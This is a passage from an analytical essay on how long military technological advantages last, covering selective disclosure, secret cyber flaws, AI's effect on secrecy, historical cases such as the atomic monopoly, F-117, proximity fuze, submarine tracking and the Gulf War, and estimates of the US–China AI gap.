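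The submarine case suggests that a country can sometimes safely reveal how effective a weapon is. The admirals of the 1980s disclosed how well their methods worked without explaining them, and the Soviet Union had already learned a good deal from Walker, so they gave away little that a rival could copy. This approach works less well for a capability nobody else has thought of, because the news that it exists may be what helps a rival most.

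### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Holmes recommends disclosing what a weapon can do while keeping its technical details secret. A navy can reveal that its missiles can hit a ship from several hundred miles away without revealing how they find their targets.

The United States apparently went further with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It had learned from French intelligence which Western technology Soviet spies were seeking, and allegedly fed them false information about how stealth worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found that the Soviet Union knew enough to expect stealth aircraft, but the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Green and Long take this as a sign that partial disclosure can work. But countering stealth was very hard, so the Soviet Union might have failed even without being deceived.

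A state can also show off a capability it does not have. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army tested an interceptor designed to hit a ballistic missile. The organisers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. Before the fourth test they removed the explosives but made the target easier to detect, and the interceptor hit it. Mahnken writes that the Pentagon gave up the deception partly because the Soviet Union might find out, which would have damaged the belief in American technical superiority that the deception relied on.

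### The B-1, the F-117 and the B-2

The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly from the start. This suited the bomber's purpose of making the Soviet Union spend more on air defence, which already took about 15% of the Soviet military budget. But Soviet knowledge of the B-1 also influenced the Tu-160 bomber, so the openness probably helped the Soviet Union imitate it.

The F-117 stealth aircraft was a secret programme, but *Aviation Week* described stealth research in June 1975, within a year of the first studies. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing stealth technology. The F-117 itself was in service for five years before the Pentagon showed it to the public in November 1988. The Air Force nearly used it against Libya in 1986, but Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, did not want to reveal it.

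Some of this fits Green and Long's theory well. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, was spying for the United States, and in 1985 American intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade. The United States therefore had good reason to think that revealing stealth would do little harm.

But party politics seems to have influenced both announcements. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel an earlier version of the B-1. He also had a practical reason, since the programme would soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics, and waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. A rival that treats every disclosure as a calculated signal may therefore read too much into it.

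Secrecy can make a weapon more expensive and less useful in battle. The US Air Force made security the first priority of the B-2 stealth bomber programme, ahead of the aircraft's performance, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15% to its cost. In the 1860s, France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, so secretly that its army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun had little effect on the war with Prussia in 1870.

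Mahnken suggests that before revealing a capability, a government should ask how much its rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, and how quickly and at what cost the rival could counter it. The government should also ask how soon it could make its next move. Britain was well placed to make its next move soon with Oboe, its wartime bombing aid.

### A model of disclosure in a crisis

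Long doubts that revealing a secret capability in a crisis is very useful, and Mahnken thinks it is unlikely to override the political reasons for the conflict. Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a report from the think tank CSIS. Their mathematical model has two states, an aggressor and a defender, in a long competition where each sees the other's gain as its own loss. Each side knows more about its own forces than its rival does. War would hurt both, so they would rather bargain, but their dispute may be over something they cannot easily divide, such as control of Taiwan.

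In the model, a state has three reasons to reveal a capability in a crisis. A much stronger state whose rival underestimates it can reveal a weapon instead of moving forces towards the rival. If the two sides are about equal and one is taking reckless risks, the other can reveal a weapon to make it reconsider. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can reveal a new capability to restore its reputation.

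All three depend on the rival noticing the disclosure, believing it and revising its estimate of the military balance. This is a large assumption about a reckless rival. The report accepts that a leader may gamble because of problems at home rather than a misjudgment of the balance, and such a leader has less reason to stop after learning that the balance is worse than they believed.

Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States because the Russian army did poorly in Ukraine. This is plausible, but it would be hard to count as a success for the model because Russia was already doing it in March 2018, when President Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons. The report gives no equations for the model, so readers cannot check how the results would change if, for example, the rival could find a countermeasure within a year.

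The disagreement with Long is narrower than it looks. A state may not mind losing a capability after disclosing it if the disclosure ends a crisis with a settlement the rival cannot easily undo. But if the rival only postpones its plans, the state has lost the capability and gained only a delay.

### When using a secret now beats waiting

A secret can also lose its value while its owner waits. Suppose a state has found a way to switch off a rival's radars that will work only once. Using it today in a minor conflict would be worth 40 points, while using it in a major crisis would be worth 100. Each month there is a 2% chance that the major crisis begins. If it does not, there is some chance that the rival finds and fixes the weakness, which makes the secret worthless.

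The value of waiting is 100 points multiplied by the chance that the crisis comes before the discovery:

| Monthly chance of discovery | Chance that the crisis comes first | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 67 points | Wait |
| 3% | 40% | 40 points | About equal |
| 10% | 17% | 17 points | Use it now |

The answer changes if the state has two independent ways to switch off the radars and either would be enough in the crisis. Suppose the monthly chance of discovery is 3%. If the state keeps both, the chance that at least one still works when the crisis comes is about 55%. If it uses one now, that chance falls to 40%, so it gives up about 15 points of future value and gains 40 today. This example illustrates Green and Long's point about replaceable capabilities, but the calculation fails if the rival's repair closes both weaknesses at once.

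The example leaves out deterrence, which could make disclosure better than either using the secret or waiting. It also assumes that the state knows the chance of discovery. In practice the state has to guess, and it may keep relying on a secret flaw that its rival fixed months ago.

### Why cyber capabilities are hardest to keep

Many cyberattacks rely on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Long uses such flaws as his standard example of a fragile capability, because the maker may be able to fix one by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. Using the flaw can also give the victim a copy of the attacker's program, which analysts can study to find the flaw. The victim may be able to adapt the program to attack others who haven't yet installed the fix. A rival can learn a lot from a captured bomber too, but copying a bomber takes far longer than copying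 a program.

The political scientist Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons differ in kind from other weapons because they can do harm only temporarily. How long one lasts depends on the flaw it exploits, how it gets in, what it does once inside, and the skill of the attacker and the defender. He concludes that their short life favours great powers, presumably because they are best able to keep replacing the weapons. He also thinks it may help explain why cyberweapons deter poorly.

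*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, seems at first to contradict him. It examined more than 200 flaws that a private research group had found, along with the programs the group had written to exploit them. On average, 6.9 years passed before a flaw became public. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. The flaws came from a single group, so they may not be typical.

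The two findings are compatible because a flaw can stay secret for years if nobody uses it, but using it gives the victim a reason to look for it. An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a monthly chance of discovery of about 1.2%. At that rate, waiting would be worth about 63 points in the radar example, so a government in 2017 often had good reason to save its best flaws.

AI has since made it much easier to search software for flaws. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Any government that had been keeping either flaw secret for later use could no longer use it against sites that installed the fix.

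One case does not show how far the average life has fallen. If AI cut it from 6.9 years to one year, the monthly chance of discovery would rise to about 8%, and waiting in the radar example would be worth only about 20 points. Governments would then have a reason to use the flaws they hold early, or not to collect them at all.

But the same AI can find new flaws. A government that finds them as fast as its rivals fix old ones needs to worry less about losing any single flaw, though it would have to keep searching. Over time, AI that finds flaws should favour defenders if programmers fix flaws faster than they write new ones, and attackers if many owners are slow to install the fixes.

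### Whether AI makes secrets harder or easier to keep

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, describes two opposing effects of AI on secrecy. A country might use AI to work out a rival's secrets without stealing anything. It might also use AI to make discoveries inside a data centre, where a rival has almost no way to see them.

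The paper separates secrets about people from secrets about the physical world. AI could infer a government's private war plans from patterns in its public behaviour, but the government can change those plans. Facts of physics and mathematics do not change, so a good enough AI system could in principle rediscover any of them. The paper's example is GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography.

Research in a data centre avoids many of the activities that used to reveal a weapons programme. Research on stealth aircraft needed outdoor test ranges and secret air bases, but a new method for jamming a radar might need only a good simulation until someone builds the jammer. Outsiders may notice a large data centre, but it looks much the same whether its computers are designing drugs or missiles.

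Both effects are probably strongest for the same kinds of secret. Algorithms, codes and software flaws are easy to discover inside a data centre, and a rival's AI can also find them without a laboratory. Fighter engines are hard for AI to rediscover, because much of the know-how is in people and factories, and they are hard to hide once testing begins, so neither effect would much change how long their secrets last.

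The two effects together could be dangerous even if they cancelled out on average. A government would know less about what its rival had found and be less confident that its own secrets were safe. As the radar example shows, a higher chance of discovery makes using a secret weapon early more attractive. Pruet and colleagues warn that when governments know little about a rival's abilities, they can fear threats in ways that encourage them to strike first.

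Governments could measure how well AI rediscovers secrets. They could train a model only on text from before 1970 and see how much computing power it needs to find what GCHQ found. A government could also give current models only public information about its own secret weapons and have cleared officials mark the answers. Pruet and colleagues caution that testing existing models gives too little warning, so governments would need to repeat the tests on each new generation and see how fast the results improve.

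Concealment is harder to measure because outsiders don't know about the projects that stay hidden. But governments could record how long each of their own projects ran before a journalist, a company or a foreign intelligence service described it correctly. Stealth is a useful comparison, because the press reported the research within a year but the public did not see the F-117 for another thirteen. If work done mostly in data centres regularly goes unnoticed for several years, and new models are no better at working out the details from public information, then AI is helping governments keep secrets more than it is helping rivals discover them.

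## Cases in which the first mover stayed ahead

In the radio war of 1940 to 1945, a new device typically kept its advantage for about eight months. The United States has held some military advantages for much longer. It was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, its first stealth aircraft was in service for fifteen years before anyone shot one down, and it could follow Soviet submarines across oceans for about two decades. The advantages it gained from the proximity fuze in the Second World War and from its weapons in the 1991 Gulf War lasted until the fighting stopped.

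### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later.

The Soviet Union had a small bomb project before it saw the American weapon. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred from this that they must be working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to say so. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and two weeks later Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his former secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme.

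Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists thought they could design a better one, but copied the American bomb first because they knew it worked. They tested their own design in 1951. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

Espionage could not supply uranium or factories. The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945. It took more than a hundred tonnes from Germany and then opened mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. Its first reactor for making bomb material started up only in June 1948. The American project had taken about three years from the army's takeover in 1942 to the first test, while the Soviet crash programme took four, so copying took about 1.3 times as long as the original. The average for Mansfield's commercial products was 0.7, and most of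 those companies had no stolen designs. (They also had not just lost much of their industry in a war.)

American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

For most of those four years, the United States also had few bombs. It had about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1948, assembling one bomb took about 40 men more than two days, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. The United States was far ahead in research, but for much of the monopoly it had barely fielded the weapon. Its numerical advantage was greatest after the monopoly ended. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five.

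The American atomic monopoly brought few visible political gains. The Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent B-29s to Britain during the blockade, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, a few months before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, but the success of the airlift explains this at least as well as fear of an atomic attack does.

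An American threat to destroy Soviet cities over Berlin or Prague would have been hard to believe, because the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response and the American public had just been through a world war. The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet invasion of western Europe, but nobody can be sure that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

Copying ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb because no defence was good enough. Soviet radars and jet fighters would probably have inflicted heavy losses on American bombers. But Britain's Bomber Command lost only about 12% of its aircraft on its worst night over Germany. If Soviet defences had shot down four times that share of 50 bombers carrying one atomic bomb each, about 26 would still have got through. The Soviet Union needed a way to make the United States unwilling to attack. Its own bomb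 therefore also served as a countermeasure, because the Soviet Union could use it to threaten retaliation, first against America's allies and later against America itself.

### The F-117 stealth aircraft

The F-117 had flat, angled surfaces that reflected radar waves away from the radar, and coatings that absorbed some of the rest. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of how strongly the aircraft reflects. A radar that detects an ordinary aircraft at 200 kilometres will therefore detect one that reflects a ten-thousandth as much at only 20. Radars whose coverage used to overlap then have wide gaps between them.

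The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon kept it hidden for five years. Mahnken studied this as a case of selective disclosure. It first saw combat over Panama in 1989. In 1991 it flew about 1,300 missions against Iraq without a loss, many of them over Baghdad, which had some of the country's strongest air defences.

On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against Serbia, a missile battery commanded by Zoltán Dani shot down an F-117 near Belgrade with an S-125, a Soviet missile from the early 1960s.

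Dani's crew first found the aircraft with a P-18, an old radar whose waves are about two metres long. Angled surfaces work best against waves much shorter than the surfaces. Two-metre waves are closer in size to parts such as the tail fins, which scatter them in many directions whatever shape the fins are. But a long-wave radar gives only a rough position unless its antenna is enormous. A beam six degrees wide, typical of such a radar, is about 2.6 kilometres across at 25 kilometres. The P-18 could show the crew where to look, but a second radar with shorter waves had to guide the missile, and that radar could detect the F-117 only at close range.

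The Serbian crew's tactics mattered as much as the radar. Like the North Vietnamese, they switched on their guidance radar for only seconds at a time and moved the battery often. NATO made their task easier by sending F-117s along similar routes on successive nights, reportedly without enough support from jamming aircraft on the night of the shootdown. These details come largely from the recollections of people on each side, which do not all agree.

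Serbia's downing of an F-117 in 1999 showed that the aircraft was vulnerable, but it didn't end NATO's advantage. NATO flew about 38,000 sorties in the campaign and lost only two crewed aircraft to Serbian fire. Long-wave radar was a partial countermeasure that needed a skilled crew, a predictable target and some luck.

Copying took even longer, and no rival had a stealth fighter in service until China's J-20 in 2016 or 2017, about 33 years after the F-117. By then the United States had retired the F-117 from combat and was flying two newer stealth fighters. The comparison is a little loose because the F-117, despite its "F" for fighter, was a small bomber.

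The F-117 allowed the United States to attack well-defended targets on the first night of a war, with fewer supporting aircraft than it had needed over North Vietnam. But there were only 59 production aircraft, and they fought only against much weaker countries. Nobody knows how long they would have lasted against the Soviet air defences their designers had in mind.

### The proximity fuze

Early in the Second World War, anti-aircraft gunners had two kinds of fuze. One went off only if the shell hit the aircraft. The other went off after a set time, and an error of a fraction of a second could make the shell burst too far away to do damage. The proximity fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of the shell that sent out radio waves and detonated the shell when the reflection from a target became strong enough.

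The cruiser USS *Helena* was the first ship to shoot down an aircraft with proximity-fuzed shells, near Guadalcanal on 5 January 1943. According to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*, these shells made up a quarter of the anti-aircraft shells that the US Navy's five-inch guns fired that year, but accounted for 51% of the aircraft those guns shot down. That made them about three times as effective as shells with time fuzes. By the end of the war, better versions were six times as effective.

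Inventors in several countries had patented proximity fuzes, so the idea was not secret. German work began in the early 1930s and was still unfinished when the war ended. According to a 1945 account in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, the American achievement was to build one that worked and could be mass-produced. Its glass radio tubes had to survive an acceleration of about 20,000 times gravity when the gun fired. Each fuze had about 130 miniature electronic parts, according to HistoryNet, and the United States made more than 22 million of them for over $1 billion, or about $45 each.

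Some American air force generals opposed the project because they feared that Germany would recover a fuze and use copies against Allied bombers. The Allied chiefs of staff therefore banned the fuze anywhere the enemy might recover one, which in practice limited it to use over water, according to Allen's history of the fuze. When a dud from a ship landed on Sicily in 1943, headquarters sent a patrol to find it. Even the name was secret, so people called it the "VT fuze", according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command for ships.

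The Allies relaxed the ban as their needs changed. In June 1944 they let guns on the English coast use the fuze against V-1 flying bombs, because duds would fall in the sea or on friendly soil. The share of V-1s destroyed rose from 24% to almost 80% in about a month, though new radars and automatic gun-aiming equipment also helped. On 25 October they allowed the fuze over land, initially to protect Antwerp from V-1s.

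Artillery shells that burst above soldiers on the ground came last. On 16 December, the first day of the German offensive in the Ardennes, an American artillery commander fired them without permission, to help a unit under attack. The chiefs of staff lifted the remaining restrictions five days later.

The Germans then had less than five months to respond. HistoryNet says they never realised why Allied artillery had become so accurate, but Allen cites an American intelligence report that German commanders offered a reward for an intact fuze, so they must at least have known that the shells contained something new. Invention & Technology reports that they collected fragments but could not piece them together before the war ended, so they did not learn enough to copy the fuze or jam it.

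Jamming might have been fairly easy for someone who knew how the fuze worked. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, asked Winfield Salisbury, an expert on radar jamming, to try to defeat the fuze. Within two weeks Salisbury had a jammer that set off shells about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40, according to the history site WW2DB. Bush kept the jammer even more secret than the fuze.

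Germany probably could not have mass-produced the fuze in time even with a specimen, but it might have built jammers. The ban on using the fuze over land therefore seems to have made sense, though more because of the risk of jamming than because of the copying the generals feared. But the ban also meant that for most of 1944 the US Army could not fire the shells at German troops, even though it had effective ones for most of its guns.

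The secret was less well kept from the Soviet Union, then an ally. Fandom's wiki article *Proximity fuze* says that Julius Rosenberg, an American who spied for the Soviets, stole a working fuze and gave it to their intelligence service.

### The hunt for Soviet submarines

Water blocks radar and most light, so navies find submarines mainly by listening. The first nuclear submarines were fast and could stay underwater for weeks, but they were always loud because the pumps that cooled the reactor could not stop. Their machinery also produced steady tones, which made the submarines much easier to detect because a filter can remove noise at other frequencies. If the background noise is spread evenly over 1,000 hertz, a filter that lets through only one hertz around the tone removes 99.9% of the noise.

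From the 1950s the United States laid a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, on the ocean floor in lines about 1,000 feet long. In July 1962, microphones off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine passing between Greenland and Britain, thousands of kilometres away. After the network detected a submarine, aircraft and other submarines could go to the area and follow it, sometimes for its whole patrol.

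The US Navy knew that quieter submarines would make SOSUS much less useful, and it expected the Soviet Union to build them soon. It therefore practised against its own submarines, which were the quietest in the world. Its designers tried to build boats that SOSUS could not hear, while the engineers who ran SOSUS tried to hear them, so each group's progress gave the other a harder problem. The Soviet navy took longer to start a comparable effort to quiet its own boats.

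The United States gained its lead in submarine quieting through many small improvements rather than a single invention. In 1965 Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the navy, told Congress that the technology contained no secrets or real magic, and that American engineers had worked step by step, examining every machine, how it was mounted and how it connected to the sea outside. When one shipyard's first submarine of a new class turned out surprisingly noisy, the cause was many small imperfections in suppliers' parts, not a particular flaw in the design. A rival could know all this and still need years to train its shipyards, as the Gillis would expect.

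Geography also favoured the United States. To reach the open Atlantic from their northern bases, Soviet submarines had to pass through waters where the Americans and their allies could wait for them.

The Soviet Union responded more slowly than almost anyone in the US Navy had expected. American experts predicted that the Soviet submarines of 1976 would be much quieter, and lost credibility when they were not. Some of the long American lead was therefore due to Soviet priorities rather than American actions.

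The Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union counter American tracking of its missile submarines by revealing how easily the Americans could follow them. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles that could fly about 4,000 miles. Submarines carrying them no longer had to pass the American listening posts, so this countermeasure did not depend on making the boats quieter.

In 1978 the Soviet Union began deploying the Victor III, the first of its submarines that was quieter than the Americans expected. In the mid-1980s came the Akula, which was about as quiet as many American submarines then in service. The milling machines the Soviet Union bought illegally from a Toshiba subsidiary probably helped with the Akula's propellers, but they arrived in the early 1980s, too late to explain the Victor III. Soviet engineers had evidently made a good deal of progress on their own.

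The American advantage was very large from about 1960 to 1980 and then shrank. Some of it remained when the Cold War ended, because most Soviet submarines were still older and louder than the Akula. But tracking a single Akula could require a large part of the American forces in the area.

Even without a war, this advantage led the Soviet navy to keep many of its best attack submarines near home to protect its missile submarines, which left fewer to threaten American ships. But most outside analysts doubted that American submarines could find and destroy enough of the missile submarines in their home waters, and even a few survivors could have destroyed many cities. A twenty-year lead in an important technology did not enable the United States to disarm a serious rival safely.

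### The 1991 Gulf War

The strongest example for Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defences. The American-led coalition bombed it for almost six weeks and then defeated it in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He uses the war to illustrate what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do.

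*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argued that technology alone cannot explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its 1967 victory. Many Iraqi conscripts surrendered quickly, but at least 600 tanks in Iraq's better divisions survived the bombing and fought back. Yet US Marines in 1960s-era tanks, without the advanced sights and armour of the army's M1A1, also suffered very few losses.

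Biddle argues that modern weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. He examined in detail the battle at 73 Easting, a map line where a small American armoured force met a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops, in a sandstorm. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, and the Americans lost one to Iraqi fire.

The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed the Americans where to aim, and American shells went straight through the sand. Iraqi forward observers also gave no warning that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews were probably outside their tanks, and some seem to have thought the first explosions were another air raid.

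Researchers had rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation, which let Biddle change one thing at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| What the simulation changed | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Iraqis have warning, but still poor positions | About 2 |
| Iraqis are properly dug in, but have no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis are properly dug in and have warning | Almost 50 |
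| Americans have no thermal sights (which detect heat) | 16 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

In the simulation, when the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30, so the Americans came off worse. American losses also rose sharply when the Americans had older technology or made a mistake. They stayed very low, as in the real battle, only when American technology and troops were good and Iraqi troops were bad.

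The political scientist Daryl Press disagreed, arguing that the coalition's technology and its skill would each have been enough to rout Iraq. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that the harder question was why coalition losses were so much lower than Israel's in 1967, when Israel also routed its opponents. Biddle also pointed out that American tanks were not invulnerable. At Wadi al-Batin, a battle Press used as evidence, at least 76 of Iraq's best tanks scored only 4 to 11 hits at very short range, but Iraqi fire still destroyed four M1A1s.

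For Aschenbrenner's purposes, though, the easier question may be the right one. A state that wants to dominate its rival needs to win decisively, and might accept ten times as many casualties to do so. Biddle's results are also less encouraging for a follower than they seem. Correcting one of the two mistakes barely helped the simulated Iraqis, and in the run without mistakes their crews were assumed to be as good as American ones in every other way. Few armies could meet that standard. If Biddle is right, a large technological lead can still be devastating against a moderately competent opponent.

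His argument does show that the war is a poor measure of how much a 20- or 30-year lead in technology helps. Some of the result came from a gap in skill, which more research would not automatically reproduce. The technological gap was also uneven, since the Marines' tanks were an older design than Iraq's best ones.

A more basic difficulty is that Iraq was not a peer. It imported its advanced weapons, so it could not copy the coalition's weapons or develop much to counter them. It had no nuclear weapons, no great power fighting beside it and almost no chance of striking the United States. It also let the coalition spend five months moving troops into Saudi Arabia. China or Russia could use its own industry to copy or counter a new American weapon, and could threaten nuclear retaliation in the meantime. The Gulf War shows what happens when a leader with a large advantage fights a country that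 can't respond in time. It doesn't show whether a major power would be in that position, which is the disputed part of Aschenbrenner's argument.

The political results were also more modest than the military ones. The coalition achieved its main aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and the United States spent twelve years trying to contain him before it invaded in 2003. The National Interest's *America's Success in the Gulf War Forever Changed the World* concludes that American force solved problems only temporarily.

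The war also showed other countries what they would have to match. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) describes how the Chinese military studied the war and concluded mainly that its services must learn to fight together with modern technology. According to the article, China paid too little attention to the coalition's superior training. Even so, China spent the following decades building missiles and aircraft to keep American forces at a distance, so the demonstration probably shortened America's advantage over its most important rival.

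### What the long-lasting advantages had in common

| Case | How long it lasted | What preserved it | What ended it | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly | 4 years | Soviet lack of uranium and reactors | A Soviet copy | Perhaps deterrence in Europe, few concessions |
| F-117 | 15 years to the first loss, 33 to a rival stealth fighter | Difficulty of manufacture, early secrecy, weak opponents | Gradual: better radars and tactics, then rival aircraft | Attacks on well-defended targets with few losses |
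| Proximity fuze | 32 months, but under 5 against German troops | Difficulty of manufacture, limits on its use | The end of the war | Many more aircraft and flying bombs shot down |
| Submarine detection | About 20 years, then a smaller lead | Constant improvement, geography, Soviet neglect | Longer-range missiles and quieter submarines | Kept Soviet submarines on the defensive |
| Gulf War weapons | The whole war, about six weeks | Iraq's isolation and mistakes | The ceasefire | Freed Kuwait at very low cost |

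Complexity helped the first mover in every case, but it protected weapons much better against copying than against countermeasures. The Soviet Union took four years to build the bomb even with a stolen design, and American submarines were quiet because of thousands of small details. The F-117 was one of the hardest aircraft in the world to build, but Dani's crew shot one down with decades-old equipment.

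Secrecy before use did more to prevent countermeasures, as the proximity fuze shows. But keeping a weapon secret usually means using it less. The US Army had to leave its best shells in storage, and for years the US Navy restricted what its own crews could know about SOSUS.

A weak opponent and a short war often go together. Israel's destruction of Syria's missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley in 1982 is another example, since it was mostly over in a day. In such a war, the leader's advantage has to last only until the enemy gives up. Germany was a strong opponent, but it faced the new artillery shells too late to respond.

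The submarine contest is the only case in which the leader kept a clear advantage for decades over a rival that was rich, capable and trying to compete, and it did so through a series of improvements. Suppose a rival always needs five years to match the leader's latest model. If the leader brings out a better one every four years, the rival never catches up. If the leader takes six years, the two are level for one year in every six. A lead of this kind can last a long time, but the leader has to keep funding new models, and the rival may be only one model behind at any moment.

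### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these cases partly because the advantages were large or lasted a long time. Few people remember the German bombing beam Y-Gerät, which the British were jamming by the time the Germans first relied on it. For example, if 10 of every 100 new weapons gave their owner an advantage of more than five years, and historians wrote about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, almost half the weapons in their books would have given a long advantage, compared with one in ten of all new weapons.

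There are also only five cases, all of them American. The United States had the world's largest economy throughout, so these cases provide little evidence of how a smaller leader would fare, or one whose rival had a comparable economy.

Two of the advantages ended because a war ended, so nobody knows how long they would otherwise have lasted. If the Second World War had continued for another year, German engineers might have found an intact proximity fuze and learned to jam it, and the fuze would now be an example of a weapon that was quickly countered.

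There may also be a bias in the other direction, because histories leave out secret capabilities that still work, and governments have good reason to hide the ones that have lasted longest. It is hard to say how many there are. Researchers can therefore use the cases governments have revealed to learn what helped first movers stay ahead, but not to estimate how often they do.

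## Whether a rival can keep up in AI itself

If AI can do much of the work of copying and countering weapons, a follower's speed will depend partly on how good its own AI is. China is the closest rival to the United States in AI, and most recent estimates of the gap range from three to seven months.

Researchers usually estimate the gap with open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. The leading American companies mostly offer closed models, which people can use over the internet but cannot download.

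### How researchers measure the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the general gap between open-weight and closed models, using an index that puts the test scores of older and newer models on one scale. An open-weight model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By 3 December the best closed model had 368 points.

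The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Moonshot had launched the model on 24 October, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Counting from the launch, Moonshot was 53 days behind.

Looking back shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month, the follower gains 5, and the follower is 30 points behind. The leader was at the follower's current score three months ago, but the follower needs six months to reach the leader's current score, and by then it is 60 points behind.

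Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. That fell between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). In October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, the figure Barry gives in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

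The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly smaller gap. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI later tested models by having them attack simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, launched in October, did about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

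Estimates conflict on whether China is further behind in cybersecurity than in AI generally. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap on its general index at four months, smaller than its cybersecurity figure. But the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. By that comparison, China was closer in cybersecurity.

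### What the estimates miss

These estimates exclude models that companies use only internally. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that accounts for this, probably because outsiders don't know when those models were finished.

The true gap equals the public gap plus the time the leader keeps its models private before release, minus the time the follower does. If the public gap is three months, and the leader uses each model internally for five months before release while the follower does so for one, the true gap is seven months. The true gap could also be smaller than the public one, if the follower keeps its models private for longer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models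 proprietary. If so, open-weight models will increasingly understate China's capabilities.

Public tests may also make followers look better than they are, since developers can train for the tests and the questions can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

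A test that has become too easy hides the gap, because every good model gets nearly full marks. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* avoids this by scoring each generation against the best results of its time. By that measure, open-weight models were far behind in the days of GPT-3.5, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5.

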